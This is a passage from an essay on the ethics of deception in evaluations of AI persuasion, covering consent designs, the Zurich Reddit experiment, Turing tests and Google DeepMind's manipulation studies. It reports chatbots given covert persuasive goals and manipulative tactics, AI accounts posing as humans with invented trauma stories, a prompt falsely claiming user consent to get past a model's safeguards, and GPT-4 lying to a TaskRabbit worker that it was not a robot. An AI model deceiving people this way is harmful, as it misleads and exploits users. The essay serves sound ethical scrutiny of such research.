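| Shen and colleagues | That they would not describe all details at the start | Most of the chatbots had a hidden goal and manipulative tactics | No, only incomplete disclosure |
| Danry and colleagues | That they would ask about attitudes to information and AI | About half of the AI's feedback was deceptive | No |

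These verdicts depend on whether a participant who learned the truth afterwards would recognize what happened as something she had agreed to. She needs to have known beforehand that someone might mislead her on purpose, and roughly which part of the study might involve it.

Among the AI studies, Costello and colleagues came closest to warning participants about the deception. Their warning was rightly about the information, but "might not be accurate" sounds like a standard chatbot disclaimer, and most readers would take it as a warning about mistakes. They could have written that the AI "may have instructions to give you false information," which is hardly longer and describes what they did.

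Velez and colleagues told participants that they might encounter "persuasive information," but not that it would come from the chatbot. Participants used the chatbot for paid tasks that included fact-checking political claims, so they could easily have taken the phrase to mean those claims. The chatbot's instructions were headed "Private confidential goals," and in simulated exchanges before the launch, its default model did not reveal them when asked. Agreeing to encounter persuasion doesn't amount to agreeing to use an assistant with hidden persuasive goals. The omission also matters more than it would in a ten-minute chat, because eight weeks of ordinary use gave participants time to come to rely on the assistant.

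Shen and colleagues describe their study as authorized deception. They truthfully told participants that they would be talking to an AI and that "we will not describe all study details up front." But the second statement disclosed only that details would be left out, and participants had good reason to think that the assistant was trying to help them. The form also listed "mild persuasive language" as a risk, but a person who accepted that might well object to the tactics on the researchers' list, which included guilt, shame and gaslighting (making people doubt their own perceptions).

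MIT's ethics committee exempted the study by Danry and colleagues as a benign behavioral intervention, although participants had not agreed beforehand to being misled. The committee presumably did not count false feedback as deception about the study's nature or purposes. That is odd, because the experiment's purpose was to study false feedback about news.

### Prolific's standing permission

The recruitment platform Prolific asks its members a general question about whether they would take part in studies that involve deception. Researchers planning such a study must recruit only members who have answered, "Yes, I would be comfortable to take part in such a study." Members can't see which screening questions a researcher has applied, so someone who joins a deceptive study does not know that her answer applies to it.

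Consent given long in advance can be valid, as when athletes agree to unannounced drug tests. But athletes know what a drug test involves, whereas Prolific members who agree to be deceived may encounter a false study topic, an AI posing as another participant or a promised bonus that never arrives. A member who was thinking only of a false topic has formally accepted all three. Members also have a financial reason to agree, since refusing excludes them from some paid studies.

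The opt-in removes people who object to deception in principle without making anyone suspicious of a particular study. That is an advantage over a notice for measuring how unsuspecting people behave, but the opt-in is too general as a form of consent. Prolific could improve it by asking separately about false topics, hidden AI, concealed attempts to influence people, false information and fake bonuses. The woman who lost her savings could then accept false topics and refuse concealed influence.

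Prolific also bans some deceptions regardless of what members have agreed to. Researchers may not simulate collecting personal data, even if they store nothing and add a disclaimer. This rules out, for example, a fake identity check or an interface that resembles a real financial system, so the developer couldn't make its savings study look like a real bank's login page.

### Asking other people, or asking afterwards

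Surrogate consent means asking a comparable group, such as Clarke's peer consultants, whether they would agree to the study. The participants still do not know about the deception, so researchers can measure everything they could with unannounced deception. The drawback is that the participants themselves have not agreed to be deceived.

The group may not agree among themselves either. The doctors and patients whom Dowrick and colleagues interviewed reached no consensus on any of the proposed designs for the antidepressant trial. A developer that asks a panel whether they would mind may get a similarly divided answer. Asking which part they mind is more useful, because the developer can then change that part or mention it on the consent form.

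Asking a participant for consent afterwards gets it from the right person, but too late for her to refuse. Letting her delete her data gives her control over the record of the conversation, but she can't undo the conversation itself. Um argues that extra payment can make things worse, because the researchers are then treating a wrong as something they can buy.

Um also thinks a planned apology is insincere, since the researchers decided to deceive people anyway and would do so again. This seems too strong. Someone who breaks a lunch date to drive a neighbor to the hospital can apologize sincerely and still do the same next time. The researchers' apology does sound insincere, though, if they never looked for an honest way to run the study.

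Deleting participants' data can also distort the results. If the savers who moved the most money are the angriest about it, removing their data will make the assistant look less persuasive than it was. Developers should still let people withdraw, but they should report how many did.

### Role-play and invented topics

In a role-play, researchers tell people everything about the study and ask them to act as if they didn't know. This can show what people think they would do, and it may reveal that an instruction is confusing. It can't show whether savers would notice a hidden sales goal, because the participants can't make themselves forget that they were told about it.

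Participants can pretend to take an action more successfully than they can pretend not to know something. To avoid causing people to spread conspiracy theories, Costello and colleagues had participants write mock social media posts and rate how likely they would be to share them. Participants expressed their real beliefs and only pretended to publish them. Costello and colleagues cite evidence that what people say they would share is a reasonable guide to what they do share, but a mock post can't show what happens when friends reply. Mock actions are still a sensible substitute whenever the real action would harm people outside the study.

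Invented topics protect participants in a different way, since nobody can go home and buy a technology fund that does not exist. But invented details can still change real beliefs. Shen and colleagues described their scenarios as fictional, yet participants chose questions they might plausibly ask a chatbot and then rated general statements, such as that investing more money is usually beneficial, even at high risk. Anyone persuaded of that left the study believing it. Invented topics protect participants only if the beliefs they form are solely about the invented thing.

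Participants have no settled opinion about an invented fund, and neither they nor their relatives have lost money in it. A developer that uses one will therefore learn how the assistant influences a fresh decision, but not whether it can change a view that someone has held for years. Participants also still aren't told about the sales goal, so inventing the fund reduces the harm of the deception but doesn't replace it.

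### Archived conversations and simulated users

Developers can avoid deceiving participants by running tests without them. In a replay, they take the opening messages of old conversations, give the chatbot a hidden goal and see how it would have answered. Replays are a good way to find out whether a model tries to persuade people. Costello and colleagues used an automated judge to decide this from the model's first substantive reply. Its decisions matched those of human coders 84 percent of the time, about as often as human coders agree with each other. If the savings assistant didn't follow its sales instruction in 95 of 100 replays, the developer might not need a human study.

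A replay is less reliable as a forecast of ordinary use. Velez and colleagues replayed participants' earlier conversations to predict who would give the chatbot the most openings to mention basic income. The ranking was useful, as the top third later averaged 1.87 persuasive conversations each, compared with 0.78 for the bottom third. The replays were much worse at predicting how the two versions of the instruction would differ. In the final replay test, the chatbot raised basic income nearly as often when told to oppose it as when told to support it. In the first week of live use, the subject came up for 29 percent of participants assigned to the supportive version but only 16 percent of those assigned to the opposing one.

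Replaying an archived conversation also can't show whether a new reply would have changed the person's mind, because they can't answer it. They also need to have agreed to let researchers reuse their messages. A bank that replays its customers' private chats without asking avoids deceiving them but still lacks their consent.

Simulated users can reply during a conversation. A second language model plays the saver, and the developer records how much its position changes. Shen and colleagues tested an easier version of this task. They gave four models the transcripts of real conversations, along with each person's first rating of a belief, and asked them to predict the final rating. The correlation between predicted and actual changes ranged from 0.38 to 0.46. The best model accounted for only about a fifth of the variation between people, and its typical error was about 20 points out of 100.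 Adding each person's age, personality and values barely improved the predictions.

Errors for individuals matter less if they cancel out, since a safety evaluation mostly needs the average. Without the personal details, the models' average errors ran from 1.3 points too low to 2.8 points too high. The average net change in belief was only about 3 points, so a developer could get the size of the effect badly wrong. Existing tools for judging manipulative or persuasive text did worse. Of nine scores that Shen and colleagues compared with the size of people's actual belief change, only one correlated significantly, and only weakly (0.14).

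The four models, which included GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, are old by late 2026 standards, and newer ones may predict people better. But to simulate a saver, a model has to generate her side of the conversation as well as her final decision. The only way to check whether the simulation resembles real savers is to test some real savers, so simulation can reduce the number of people in a study but can't yet replace them entirely.

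| Alternative | What it can measure | What it cannot measure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Authorized deception | The effect on people who know that something may mislead them | The effect on people who suspect nothing |
| Prolific's opt-in | The effect on unsuspecting people who accept deception in general | The effect on people who object to deception |
| Surrogate or after-the-fact consent | Everything that an unannounced study can | Whether each participant would have agreed |
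| Role-play | What people think they would do | Whether they would notice a hidden goal |
| Invented topics | Influence on new decisions | Influence on long-held beliefs |
| Archived conversations | Whether and how a chatbot tries to persuade | How people respond |
| Simulated users | Which versions of a chatbot deserve a human test | Reliably, how far real people would move |

### A consent notice for the savings study

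The developer could start with replays, to see whether the assistant pushes the fund at all, and then test it on people who have read a notice like this one:

> You will divide a $20 bonus between a savings account and an investment fund. The money is real, and your choice determines how much we pay you. Before you decide, you will talk with an AI assistant. We have told some of the assistants to steer people toward one option and others to stay neutral. We will not tell you which kind you have until the end. An assistant that is steering you may seem neutral and may leave out facts that matter. We have not told any assistant to give false facts, but AI can make mistakes. An independent ethics committee has checked that this form describes all the major risks. You can stop at any time, and we will still pay you. At the end, we will tell you what instructions your assistant had, and you can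 ask us to delete your data.

A saver who reads this knows that the assistant may try to influence her, how it might do so, and that her money is at stake. She doesn't know whether her assistant favors an option, or which one. The researchers withhold that information, but they don't lie to her. Miller and colleagues make the same distinction for ordinary drug trials, where participants know that they will get either a drug or a placebo, but not which.

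However, the notice reveals more than it seems to. It lists only two options, so anyone who remembers the form will be suspicious of an assistant that keeps praising the fund. The developer should expect the assistant to be less persuasive as a result, as in Orchinik and Rand's experiments. To check how much the form reveals, the developer can show it to 50 people from the same platform and ask what they think the study is about. If 40 of them write "whether an AI can talk me into a risky fund," the developer is no longer hiding the study's purpose and may as well name the fund.

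The design can also partly show whether savers would detect a sales goal. At the end, the developer can ask everyone which kind of assistant they had. Suppose 62 percent of people with a steering assistant say it was steering them, and so do 58 percent of people with a neutral one. Then savers can barely tell the difference even when they are looking for it, and customers who aren't looking would probably do no better. If savers can tell easily, the developer still doesn't know what unsuspecting customers would detect, and would have a reason to consider a test without the notice.

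## May an evaluation hide whether people are talking to an AI?

The notice for the savings study hides which option the assistant favors, but it tells people that the assistant is an AI. Some researchers hide the use of AI too. In the best-known case, researchers linked to the University of Zurich posted AI-written arguments on Reddit between November 2024 and March 2025. Readers did not know that an AI had written the arguments or that they were part of an experiment.

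### The experiment on r/changemyview

On the forum r/changemyview, a member posts an opinion and invites others to argue against it. If an argument changes the member's mind, its author gets a "delta." The researchers created accounts that looked like ordinary members' and used them to join these debates. They posted 1,783 comments and received 137 deltas, according to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*.

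*How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) describes how the comments were made and analyzes 1,532 that later became public. For each post, the researchers had language models generate 16 candidate replies. Another model picked the best one, which went online after a random delay. Some replies were generic, and some came from a model trained on comments that had won deltas. For the rest, a separate model read the member's posting history and guessed their age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics to tailor the reply.

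Many of the comments contained invented life stories. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* reproduces one such comment, from an account that posed as a male survivor of statutory rape in a discussion of sexual violence against men. Other accounts posed as a trauma counselor, a worker at a domestic violence shelter and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter.

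The models were allowed to invent identities. Trott's *Informed consent is central to research ethics* quotes a prompt that ruled out "deception and lying about facts and real events" but allowed the model to "make up a persona" and share past experiences. Invented identities were clearly routine. Jaidka and Ahmed found that 42.9 percent of the comments claimed some identity in the first person, but this figure doesn't tell us how many comments invented a trauma, because a language model did the coding and ordinary claims about jobs were counted too.

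In their prompt, the researchers also told the profiling model that the Reddit users "have provided informed consent and agreed to donate their data," although none of them had. Trott thinks they did this to get around the model's safeguards. People would consider it serious if researchers showed forged consent forms to a research assistant who had refused to profile strangers without their consent.

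The researchers reported that their comments won deltas three to six times as often as human comments, which won them about 3 percent of the time. The rate was 18 percent for personalized replies and 17 percent for generic ones. These figures are hard to check. The researchers' 1,783 comments won 137 deltas, an overall rate of about 8 percent. That is less than three times the human rate, so they must have calculated their rates from a smaller set of comments.

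### What the ethics committee advised

A researcher at the university submitted the project to a faculty ethics committee in April 2024. The Washington Post (2025) reported that the project was about using AI to reduce political polarization and that the Reddit experiment was one of its four studies. The committee called the experiment "exceptionally challenging." According to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, the committee advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules. The advice was not binding. The researchers told participants nothing and broke the forum's rule against undisclosed AI.

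The university later said that the lead researcher had left in September 2024, before starting the experiment, according to Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*. It concluded that the researchers were responsible, not the university. The moderators also complained that the researchers had added personalization without another ethics review.

In March 2025, after collecting their data, the researchers contacted the moderators and offered to debrief the forum. According to The Atlantic's *'The Worst Internet-Research Ethics Violation I Have Ever Seen'* (2025), the moderators asked for an apology and a promise not to publish, and the researchers refused. After more than a month of back-and-forth, the moderators told the forum about the experiment themselves. Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called it "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level," and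 the company banned the accounts and announced legal demands.

The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning but told the moderators that the risks were "minimal" and that suppressing the results would be disproportionate. The researchers then apologized and decided not to publish. One of them reported that they had received dozens of death threats by then.

The university promised stricter reviews and said that its committee would coordinate with online communities before future experiments. The committee's guidance from that September, the University of Zurich's *Wegeleitung für Ethik-Anträge an die Ethikkommission der Philosophischen Fakultät* (2025), requires researchers to explain any deception immediately after data collection. If they collect data covertly, they must also get people's written consent before using it. In the Reddit experiment, the researchers would have had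 to write to the members whose posts the accounts had answered. But the guidance has no rule about consulting online communities. It covers research by members of the faculty, so it is unclear what happens when someone gets the committee's advice and then leaves the faculty.

### Did the researchers need secrecy?

The researchers argued that "an unaware setting was necessary" because people who run propaganda accounts don't announce themselves. They also pointed out that members of this forum ask for arguments against their views and that a researcher had reviewed every comment for harm. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* quotes their conclusion that the topic's "high societal importance" justified breaking the rules.

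The point about the forum has some merit, because someone who posts an opinion there has agreed to let strangers try to change it. The savers in the "usability test" never agreed to that. But forum members had asked for arguments from one another, under a rule that banned undisclosed AI. The manual review is a weaker defense. According to Trott, the researchers' plan allowed them to review a comment shortly after posting it, and the review evidently did not screen out comments written as invented rape survivors.

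Also, labeling the comments as AI probably wouldn't have ruined the experiment. Boissin and colleagues found that an AI's arguments worked equally well whether people thought they came from an AI or an expert. A label would have mattered much more for the life stories, which are the hardest part of the experiment to defend, because few people would believe an AI that claimed to have been abused at 15.

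Secrecy made the setting realistic but the results hard to interpret. A delta shows that someone was impressed enough to award one, but the researchers couldn't ask whether that person still held the new view a week later. They also couldn't be sure that everyone they argued with was human, or that the humans they used for comparison had written their own comments. Velez and colleagues, by contrast, enrolled people who knew they were using an AI in a study, hid only the study's aim, and could compare participants' attitudes with those of a control group. That experiment measured persuasion considerably better, though it doesn't show how fake accounts affect a public forum.

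Trott also objects that if AI persuasion is dangerous enough to make the study important, the researchers can't simply assume that their own AI persuasion did little harm. Believing both isn't quite a contradiction, since a virologist can think a virus is dangerous and still handle a small amount of it safely. But the virologist has to explain the precautions, and the researchers mostly asserted that theirs had been enough.

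In Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), Samia Hurst, a bioethicist at the University of Geneva, describes when she would let researchers proceed without consent. The study must be low-risk, it must be the only way to answer the question, and the knowledge must be valuable enough to justify it. Researchers must also tell participants as soon as possible and let them withdraw their data. She thinks the trauma personas probably meant the Reddit experiment was not low-risk, though she admits she might not have predicted them. An ethics board could predict them by asking to see the prompts, and boards should do this for any study in which a model generates the messages.

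### Removing one wrong at a time

The experiment involved several wrongs, which critics often condemned together. The table shows what would have changed if the researchers had corrected only one of them.

| If the researchers had ... | They would have avoided ... | But they would still have ... |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Enrolled volunteers who knew that some commenters might be AI | Experimenting without consent, and most of the deception about AI | Misled volunteers with false life stories, profiled them, and broken the forum's rules |
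| Labeled the comments as AI | Hiding the AI, and most of the harm of the life stories | Experimented on people and profiled them without consent |
| Banned invented personas | Telling false life stories | Hidden the AI, profiled people without consent, and broken the forum's rules |
| Skipped the profiling | Guessing at people's ethnicity and politics | Hidden the AI, told false life stories, and broken the forum's rules |
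| Obtained the moderators' permission | Breaking the forum's rules | Deceived and profiled members who had agreed to nothing |

Hiding the AI is the mildest of these wrongs when it occurs alone. In one comment from Jaidka and Ahmed's sample, the AI defends Costco's chicken without making any claim about who is writing. A reader can judge that argument on its merits regardless of who wrote it. She is still misled into thinking a person took the trouble to answer her, and she may spend half an hour writing a reply to a program. This is a small wrong to her, but the forum depends on people's willingness to write such replies. Sara Gilbert, research director of Cornell's Citizens and Technology Lab, asked whether the forum could still serve its purpose if members stopped trusting that they were talking to people.

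A false life story is worse because readers use it as evidence. A survivor's account of how the courts treated him gives readers a reason to believe something about courts. If he doesn't exist, they have false evidence about courts as well as false information about the author, so the researchers have added content deception to identity deception. A reader might also disclose her own abuse in reply. The Coalition for Independent Technology Research's *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest* (2025) adds that the experiment wronged the marginalized groups the accounts impersonated. People may become slower to believe real survivors.

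The profiling added almost nothing, since personalized replies did only one percentage point better than generic ones. The researchers couldn't have known this beforehand, and the members' posts were already public. But someone who mentions her job in one discussion and her city in another has not given anyone a list of her likely age, ethnicity and politics. The researchers could have asked volunteers to donate their posting histories. Instead, they falsely told the model that users had done so.

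Hurst compares the moderators to a school's administration, which researchers must ask before they study the pupils. The comparison seems right, but a head teacher's permission doesn't replace the parents'. Even if moderators let researchers into the forum, members keep their right not to be deceived. The moderators said they would have refused this study if asked, although they had helped with other studies whose researchers approached them first.

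A commenter on the Retraction Watch article suggested asking members whether they would accept deceptive posts in general, or starting a new forum with permissive rules. The commenter expected most members to refuse and few people to join the new forum. That would frustrate the researchers, but they would learn how many people were willing to take part.

### Games in which one player is a machine

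Researchers can tell people that an AI is present without telling them who it is. In a Turing test, for example, a person chats with a human and a machine and tries to tell which is which. For *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) recruited 126 psychology students and 158 people from Prolific. Each participant played eight rounds, four as a judge and four as a human "witness." Judges messaged a human and an AI at the same time for up to five minutes, then chose the one they thought was human.

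The models were instructed to convince the judge that they were human. Some of the prompts also described a persona, an introverted young person who used slang and knew internet culture. With this persona, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was judged to be the human in 73 percent of its games against an actual person. Without the persona, the figure was 36 percent. For ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, it was 23 percent.

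The models' claims to be human were as false as those on Reddit, but they wronged nobody because the judges knew that one of the two witnesses would be lying. A bluff in poker wrongs nobody for the same reason. In 19 percent of games, the judges asked outright whether a witness was human, and they had no reason to trust the answer. The persona was also part of the game. A judge who hears about a stranger's exams is unlikely to rely on that story for anything except her guess.

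Judges in a Turing test are looking for a machine, unlike the Reddit users. If alert judges with a human for comparison can't identify a model, people who suspect nothing will hardly do better, so nobody needs a covert experiment to establish that the model can pass unnoticed. But a model that judges do catch might still fool someone who isn't looking. The test also measures only whether judges can identify the machine, not whether people would trust it with a secret or do what it asked.

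### Partners for an hour, a week or a month

Researchers who compare how well humans and AIs persuade people often don't tell participants which one they are talking to. In the four experiments of *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), participants consented to take part but were not told whether they were chatting with a human or an AI. The researchers also did not ask them to guess, because most participants had several conversations and the question could have influenced the later ones. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), people took a quiz while a human or an AI tried to influence their answers. In the debriefing, the researchers revealed whether the persuader had been a human or an AI and gave the correct answers, except to questions about future events.

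Not telling participants whether their partner is an AI may deceive them, depending on what they assume. Someone told only that she will discuss politics with a partner may well assume the partner is a person. Researchers can prevent this by stating in the consent form, "Your partner may be a person or an AI." This might make a few people suspicious, but they would be equally suspicious of human and AI partners, so researchers could still compare the two fairly.

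That solution is harder to use when researchers want to study people who never consider that they might be talking to an AI. Gressel and colleagues told the 22 participants in their romance scam study that they would be chatting with two people, when one was an AI. By the end of the week, 46 percent (about ten people) had complied with the AI's request and 18 percent (about four) with the human's. Victims of real scams get no warning that a new friend may be a program, and participants who got one might have spent the week testing both partners. The false statement avoided that problem, which a Turing test could not have done.

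The researchers may not have needed to make the statement in that form. The participants had agreed that the researchers could withhold some elements of the study, but "withhold" does not suggest a lie about who their friend would be. The researchers could have warned participants that they might be misled about their partners, without mentioning AI. Some would have wondered whether their partners were actors or were using false names. A few would have guessed the truth, and the researchers could have analyzed their data separately.

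Researchers can study many questions about long relationships with chatbots without hiding that the chatbot is an AI. In *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (Yun, Taranova and Wang, 2026), 22 adults spent a month chatting with "Day," a companion that they knew was an AI. The researchers hid only Day's goals for each conversation, such as getting people to talk more about their feelings, and revealed them in interviews at the end. One participant said that Day had "a mind of its own," so people can experience a chatbot as a partner with intentions even when they know it is an AI. Some participants felt empowered when they saw the goals, while others became disenchanted. Because nobody talked to a human partner, the study can't show whether people would have trusted a human less.

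| Study | What it measured | What people knew about their partner |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The Zurich experiment | How often AI comments won deltas | Nothing, and the accounts posed as human |
| Jones and Bergen | Whether judges could identify the machine | One of the two was an AI |
| *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* | Whether AI or humans persuade people more | The researchers did not tell them |
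| Gressel and colleagues | Trust and compliance over a week | The researchers told them that both were human |
| Yun and colleagues | Who seemed to control the conversation over a month | It was an AI, with goals they learned only later |

### When the "AI" is a person or a script

Reliance researchers often practice the reverse deception, telling participants that advice comes from an AI when a researcher wrote it. Collins reports that some people in the field call this "synthetic AI." Buçinca and colleagues, for instance, made up an AI food adviser and designed it to be right 75 percent of the time.

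Telling participants that answers written by researchers came from an AI is usually a milder deception than passing an AI off as human. Participants don't befriend someone who doesn't exist, and a debriefing can correct the false belief in a sentence. But the results are hard to interpret because the researchers have decided most of what makes an AI easy or hard to rely on. Over-reliance will look rare if they write obvious mistakes, which participants will catch, and common if they write subtle ones. The result then depends on the researchers' skill at writing plausible mistakes, not on a property of any AI system.

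In *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors* (Pafla, Larson and Hancock, 2024), 136 participants judged an AI's answers to questions about short texts, sometimes with explanations. People had produced some of the explanations, but the researchers presented them all as the AI's so that participants would judge the explanation and not its source, which is a sensible reason for a false label. Participants found human highlighting of the text more helpful than machine highlighting. Those who trusted the AI more also tended to perform worse.

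However, the researchers had set the AI's accuracy at 50 percent, and they acknowledge that this might explain the result about trust. If a participant who can answer 70 percent of the questions correctly on her own accepts every answer from this AI, her score falls to 50 percent. If the AI is right 90 percent of the time, accepting every answer raises her score to 90 percent. A study with an artificial error rate can show how people respond to that rate, but not whether people in general trust AI too much.

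Participants also have to believe that they are dealing with an AI. Collins suspects that many participants over the past decade did not believe this. People who think a researcher wrote the advice may follow it because they trust researchers, or reject it because they suspect a trick, and neither reaction is reliance on AI.

Researchers need scripts less now that language models can give advice on almost anything. Collins points out that a real model's output varies and is hard to control, but researchers can collect a few hundred answers in advance and choose the right and wrong ones they need. They can then truthfully say that an AI produced the advice. Deliberately choosing wrong answers without warning participants is still content deception, but at least the mistakes are ones that an AI makes.

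Having a human pose as the AI raises a more serious problem, which is privacy. A person may tell a program about her debts because she thinks nobody is listening. In *Cooperation in Online Conversations*, the researchers told participants afterwards that they had not spoken to an AI and let them have their conversations removed. One participant asked for this. Researchers planning such a study should state in the consent form that people will read the messages. That protects participants' privacy without revealing who is typing the replies.

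### People who never enrolled

Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, tested whether the model could acquire resources and copy itself without human help. The GPT-4 system card, OpenAI's safety report on the model, describes one test in which the model had to get past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. The model messaged a worker on the hiring site TaskRabbit and asked them to solve it. The worker asked, half joking, whether it was a robot. The researchers had prompted the model to reason out loud, and it reasoned that it should not reveal that it was a robot and should make up an excuse. It told the worker that it was not a robot but had a vision impairment, and the worker provided the solution.

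ARC's researchers arranged the test, and one of them operated the website for the model, though people often retell the episode as if the machine had escaped its makers' control. As far as the system card shows, the researchers had not told the model to lie. But they had given it a task it might not be able to complete honestly, and they could have refused to pass on its reply. They were therefore responsible for deceiving the worker, just as the developer of the savings assistant is responsible when a hidden sales goal leads it to invent facts about the fund.

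The harm was probably slight, since the worker had accepted a small job and did it. But unlike the other people in this section, the worker asked directly whether the client was an AI, so the argument that most people wouldn't care doesn't apply. The answer also mattered to the job, because a CAPTCHA exists to keep out software, and the worker might have refused to help a program past it. The invented disability made the deception worse by exploiting the worker's sympathy, much as the survivor on Reddit exploited readers' sympathy.

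Research rules give little protection to people who never volunteered for a study. The Common Rule covers people researchers obtain information about, but ARC wanted information about GPT-4. An ethics board could reasonably conclude that the worker was not a participant and so was not owed a consent form or a debriefing. That seems backwards, because someone who never volunteered has a stronger complaint about being used than someone who signed up for a study and misunderstood part of it.

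ARC also didn't need a stranger to find out whether the model would lie about being a robot, because a colleague could have played the worker and asked it. ARC needed an unsuspecting person only to find out whether someone would believe the lie. Even then, it could have hired workers who had agreed that some of their clients over the next month might be AI systems. Most of them would probably have stopped thinking about it after a few ordinary jobs.

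Sometimes a test has to involve outsiders, for instance when an AI agent must book a real appointment or negotiate with a real shop. In these cases, the evaluators should have a person approve each message before it is sent, and block any false answer to a sincere question about whether the sender is human. If the agent misleads someone anyway, the evaluators should tell that person promptly and pay for any wasted time. The EU's disclosure rules also favor telling people when they are dealing with an AI, although they partly exempt testing before release.

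None of this is possible for people who only read a post on a public forum. r/changemyview has about 3.8 million members, and no one knows which of them believed the invented survivor's story. An evaluator who wants to study fake accounts should therefore build a closed forum and fill it with volunteers. The study will lose some realism, but the evaluator can tell everyone who read a false story that it was false.

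## May an evaluation fake the stakes?

A participant who moves a rating slider from 40 to 75 after talking to a chatbot gives nothing up, so evaluators who want to know whether a chatbot could make people lose money ask participants to give some up. But a real choice can cause harm if a manipulative chatbot influences it, and researchers need a real charity, fund or product to receive the money. Stakes deception avoids both problems by leading participants to believe their choice has consequences when it doesn't.

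### The bonuses in Google DeepMind's studies

In 2026, Akbulut and colleagues reported nine studies of manipulation, one on each of three subjects (public policy, finance and health) in each of three countries. They tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people (3,749 in the United States, 3,590 in the United Kingdom and 2,762 in India). Participants rated their views before and after learning more about the subject. About two-thirds learned by talking with the model for at least five turns, and the rest turned over cards with one-sided arguments. The model had a covert goal, such as winning support for a policy or promoting one of two funds. For half of the people who talked with it, the researchers also told the model to use manipulative techniques.

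In the policy studies, the researchers claimed to be working with local non-profits. They invited participants to sign a petition and then to donate part of a guaranteed bonus ($3 in the United States) to a group that shared their view, so participants seemed to be giving up their own money. An American who wanted to keep federal money for public broadcasting could give to Citizens for Public Media, and an Indian who wanted to keep farm subsidies could give to Kisan Suraksha Manch. The researchers had invented all of these groups. To keep participants from finding out, they prohibited them from leaving the browser window during the study.

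In the finance studies, participants divided an imaginary $1,000 between a steady fund and a risky one. After participants revised the split, the researchers locked it in and gave them an extra dollar, which they could keep or stake on their plan. The researchers said a "Historical Market Replay" would test the plan and then double the stake, return it or halve it. Participants took a three-question quiz to show that they understood the payouts, but the replay never ran.

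In the health studies, participants chose between two fictional supplements for sleep, digestion or inflammation. They could give up some or all of their bonus for a three-to-seven-day trial supply from an online retailer. The comparison group's cards were misleading here too, because the researchers presented made-up reviews ("Worked in 2 hours!") as focus group comments.

Looking up an unfamiliar charity before giving to it is sensible. The researchers barred participants from doing so because a search would have exposed their story as false. The ban also makes the donations harder to interpret. Cautious people may have given nothing because they couldn't check the charity, while trusting people may have given to a group they would have rejected after a minute's reading.

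### Changed minds and spent money

The table shows how many people in each group switched to the side the cards or the model promoted, counting only those who started on the other side. It also shows how many people in the whole group then committed money.

| Outcome | Cards | AI with a covert goal | AI also told to manipulate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Policy: switched sides | 31% | 46% | 49% |
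| Policy: donated | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Finance: switched funds | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Finance: staked the extra dollar | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Health: switched supplements | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Health: gave up pay for a trial | 10% | 10% | 11% |

In the policy studies, the model changed many more stated views than donations, and the difference in donations could be due to chance. In the health studies, the manipulative version changed people's preferences but hardly affected what they bought. An evaluator with only the slider data would have judged the model more dangerous than the spending suggests. The contrast is weaker in relative terms, since donations rose by about a fifth and switching by about half, but still a good reason to measure more than opinions.

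The model clearly affected spending in finance. However, participants staked the dollar on whatever plan they had chosen, even one that ignored the model's advice. The stake was also hard to lose. British and American participants read that the steady fund might gain about 8 percent in a good year and lose about 2 percent in a bad one. The stake doubled after a gain of more than 5 percent and was halved only after a loss of more than 5 percent. On these figures, anyone who had put everything into the steady fund had no real prospect of losing any of the dollar by staking it. Some of the people who staked it after talking to the model may therefore have understood the rules better, so the result is poor evidence that the model talked people into something bad for them.

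Telling the model to manipulate people made no detectable difference to what they did. Each of the three topics had two behavioral measures, one involving money and one that didn't, such as signing the petition or asking to speak to a financial adviser. None of the six measures differed significantly between the group whose model was told to manipulate and the group whose model wasn't. A developer that mainly wants to measure behavior could therefore consider leaving out the instruction, so that the test itself does less wrongful manipulation.

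Participants seem to have believed the stakes were real and trusted the chatbot. Before the debriefing, Akbulut and colleagues asked them how strongly they agreed that the chatbot's main priority was helping them make the best decision for themselves. In finance, people who had talked to the manipulative version rated their agreement 3.8 out of 5 on average.

### What happened to the money

Google DeepMind's internal ethics committee, chaired by independent academics, supervised the studies. The researchers evidently worked within limits, because they let the model behave more aggressively toward simulated participants than they considered acceptable with people. When told to manipulate simulated participants, the model used a manipulative technique in 64.5 percent of its responses, about twice the rate with real participants. At the end of each study, participants went through the video,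 explanation and quiz described earlier, and those in the finance studies learned that there had been no investment.

Akbulut and colleagues do not report what they finally paid people who had donated or staked part of a bonus, and neither the paper nor its appendices contains the consent form. Suppose a participant gave 40 percent of her $3 to Citizens for Public Media. If the company returned the $1.20, she lost only the chance to support a cause she cared about. If it kept the money, it obtained $1.20 of her pay by inventing a charity. An ethics committee seems unlikely to have allowed this, but a published evaluation should report the final payments and include the consent form.

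The staked dollars are more awkward, because without a replay there was no result to pay out. If the researchers gave each participant the best outcome on offer, $3, nobody could complain about their pay. Even if all 1,203 Americans in the finance study had staked their dollar, this would have cost only about $1,200 more than paying them the $2 they could have kept. The instructions in India also contradicted the payout table, warning participants that they might lose "part or all" of a 60-rupee stake when the table showed that they could lose only half.

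Prolific lets researchers falsely promise a bonus to participants or to charity, if the participants have opted in to deceptive studies. The researchers must then "resolve" the deception in the debriefing, which could mean paying people or only telling them the truth. A better rule would require researchers to pay whatever participants reasonably thought they had earned. For many of these workers a bonus is part of their income, and an employer who made up a bonus scheme would not be excused for explaining it afterwards. Economists are stricter, and the COBE Lab's *No deception policy* (2020) forbids researchers to deceive anyone they recruit through its pool.

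*On the (Mis)Use of Deception in Web-Based Research* describes the risk that participants will close the browser before the debriefing. Someone who did this after donating would still believe that she had supported a group that does not exist.

### Making the stakes real

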